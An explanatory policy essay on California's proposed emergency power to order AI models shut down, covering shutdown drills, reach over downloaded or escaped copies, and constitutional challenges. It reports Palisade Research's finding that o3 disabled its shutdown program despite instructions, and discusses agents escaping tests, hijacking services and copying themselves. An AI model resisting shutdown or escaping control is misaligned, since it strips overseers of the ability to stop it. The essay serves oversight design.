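The California report that Newsom published in November proposes such a threshold. State officials could order a developer to halt a model at once if they had strong evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. CalMatters reports that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong, and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that it would also apply when they are unable to. In either case, the developer would be responsible first for stopping its own model.

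UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes safeguards requiring officials to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat and to lift the order once the imminent danger has passed. The order would take effect immediately and stay in force during judicial review, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it temporarily. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

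The least restrictive measure depends on what officials know. Suppose AI agents have escaped from a test and are attacking electricity companies. If officials know that all the agents run on one group of machines, they can order the developer to disconnect those machines without disrupting service to its customers. If nobody knows where the agents are running, that order might not work, and officials could justify halting the model everywhere. Good records of where its agents run would therefore protect a developer from a broad order.

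The power might not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders took the hijacked internal service offline on 5 July, so as far as the company knew, it had neither refused nor failed to act, and nothing yet looked like an imminent catastrophe. Officials could have intervened when testing resumed on 7 July only if the law treated the takeover itself as a serious risk of losing control. The power better suits a developer that knows its agents are causing damage but hesitates to stop them because doing so would interrupt its business.

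The proposal has no legal force unless California's legislature passes it, and Congress could still override it with a federal law. Even SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, did not go as far. It would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", but it did not give officials the power to order one in an emergency.

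### Can anyone test a shutdown?

Under the report's proposal, developers would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, covering training runs, autonomous agents and access to models. Independent specialists would test the procedures periodically, partly to check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

An inspector could test much of this by picking a moment, counting the agents running, ordering a shutdown and timing how long the count took to reach zero. The developer could rehearse on a copy of its commercial system to avoid interrupting customers such as hospitals. If a shutdown procedure worked in ten drills out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. A developer would need 59 successes in a row to show that the rate was below 5%. Running that many drills is practical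 for a software system, but they can be counted together only if nobody repairs or changes the system in between.

Repeating a drill also does not help if it leaves out the main difficulty, a model working against the shutdown. In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of problems and told them that a program would soon switch them off. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs, even though its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Newer models are much more capable, and they may recognise a drill. It would be safer for staff to cut power and network access and revoke passwords from a separate system that agents cannot reach, so that shutdown does not rely on the model at all. Inspectors could hire a team to try to reach that system.

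The state's reach ends where the developer's control does:

- A copy on the developer's own machines is the easiest to stop.
- A copy that a cloud provider runs for the developer's customers is within reach if the provider has agreed to the procedure beforehand.
- A copy that anyone can download is almost beyond recall. An order could make the developer take the file off its website, which would stop new downloads but leave every existing copy working.
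- A copy that a thief or an escaped agent has placed on an unknown server is out of reach until somebody finds it.

According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that models already on independent outside servers are hard to disable, and calls a full shutdown a last resort. SB 1047 had the same limit, because it defined a full shutdown as covering only models and derivatives that the developer controlled. An emergency power is therefore strongest over companies that do not publish their models. If a company does publish them, the state would have to intervene before release, when by definition no emergency would exist yet.

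### Constitutional limits

American developers can also challenge these laws in court. Requiring them to publish plans raises a question about freedom of speech, because the First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, a state can fairly easily require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. Requirements to express an opinion face a much stricter test.

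California has lost two cases of this kind. One of its laws made social media companies report twice a year on how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, and the state later agreed not to enforce it. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a rule closer to a preparedness plan. Before launching a service that children might use, a company had to assess how the service could expose children to harmful material and write a plan, with a timeline, for reducing the risk. The judges objected that the rule made companies give their opinion on which content was harmful.

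SB 53 is easier to defend because it covers weapons, hacking and loss of control, and mostly requires developers to describe their own practices. A developer could still argue that the law makes it give an opinion on whether its model is a catastrophic risk, which is controversial. The law would be harder to defend if the state extended the frameworks to political persuasion, as the EU's Code does with harmful manipulation.

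Vague standards raise a different objection, because due process requires the government to give fair notice of what it forbids. The Federal Communications Commission fined the television network ABC and its affiliates about $1.24 million for a brief scene of nudity, under a policy it had tightened only after the broadcast. The Supreme Court threw out the penalty in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). A developer fined for controls that were not "robust" could make a similar complaint if no official had explained the word.

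The Supreme Court made clear in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that courts are more tolerant of general standards in business regulation, partly because companies can ask officials what a rule means. A warning step would also help the state, because a developer that had received a letter explaining why its controls were inadequate and setting a deadline for improving them could not easily claim that it had no notice. California's present law has a different defence against vagueness claims. It mainly enforces the company's own promises, and courts are unlikely to have much sympathy for a company that says it could not understand its own framework.

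Disclosure can also destroy the value of a trade secret, and the Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing pesticide data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency could be such a taking, but only for data submitted in the years when the agency had promised confidentiality. The state AI laws try to avoid this problem by allowing redactions. New York requires developers to explain their redactions, as far as they safely can, and to keep the unredacted text for five years.

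Elon Musk's company xAI has tested several of these arguments against another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It sued in December 2025, claiming that the law took its trade secrets, compelled its speech and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had not identified specific secrets it would lose. The ruling is preliminary, and a company would have a stronger case for secrecy if its framework revealed exactly how it detects escaped agents. Giving such details to officials and verifiers in confidence would carry much less legal risk than publishing them, but groups like The Midas Project would then have less to check.

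A shutdown order raises the hardest due process question because it would take effect before the developer had a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a similar power, which let federal inspectors order a coal mine to stop all or part of its work immediately if it endangered the public. The Court accepted this because the danger was urgent, the statute set out when inspectors could act, and a mine operator could get a decision on temporary relief within five days.

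A California statute could copy that deadline, but a judge would have to assess the evidence about a model much faster than courts usually handle complex technology. A developer earning $50 billion a year would lose about $685 million in sales if the state wrongly halted all its models for five days, and legislators would have to decide whether the state should repay any of it.
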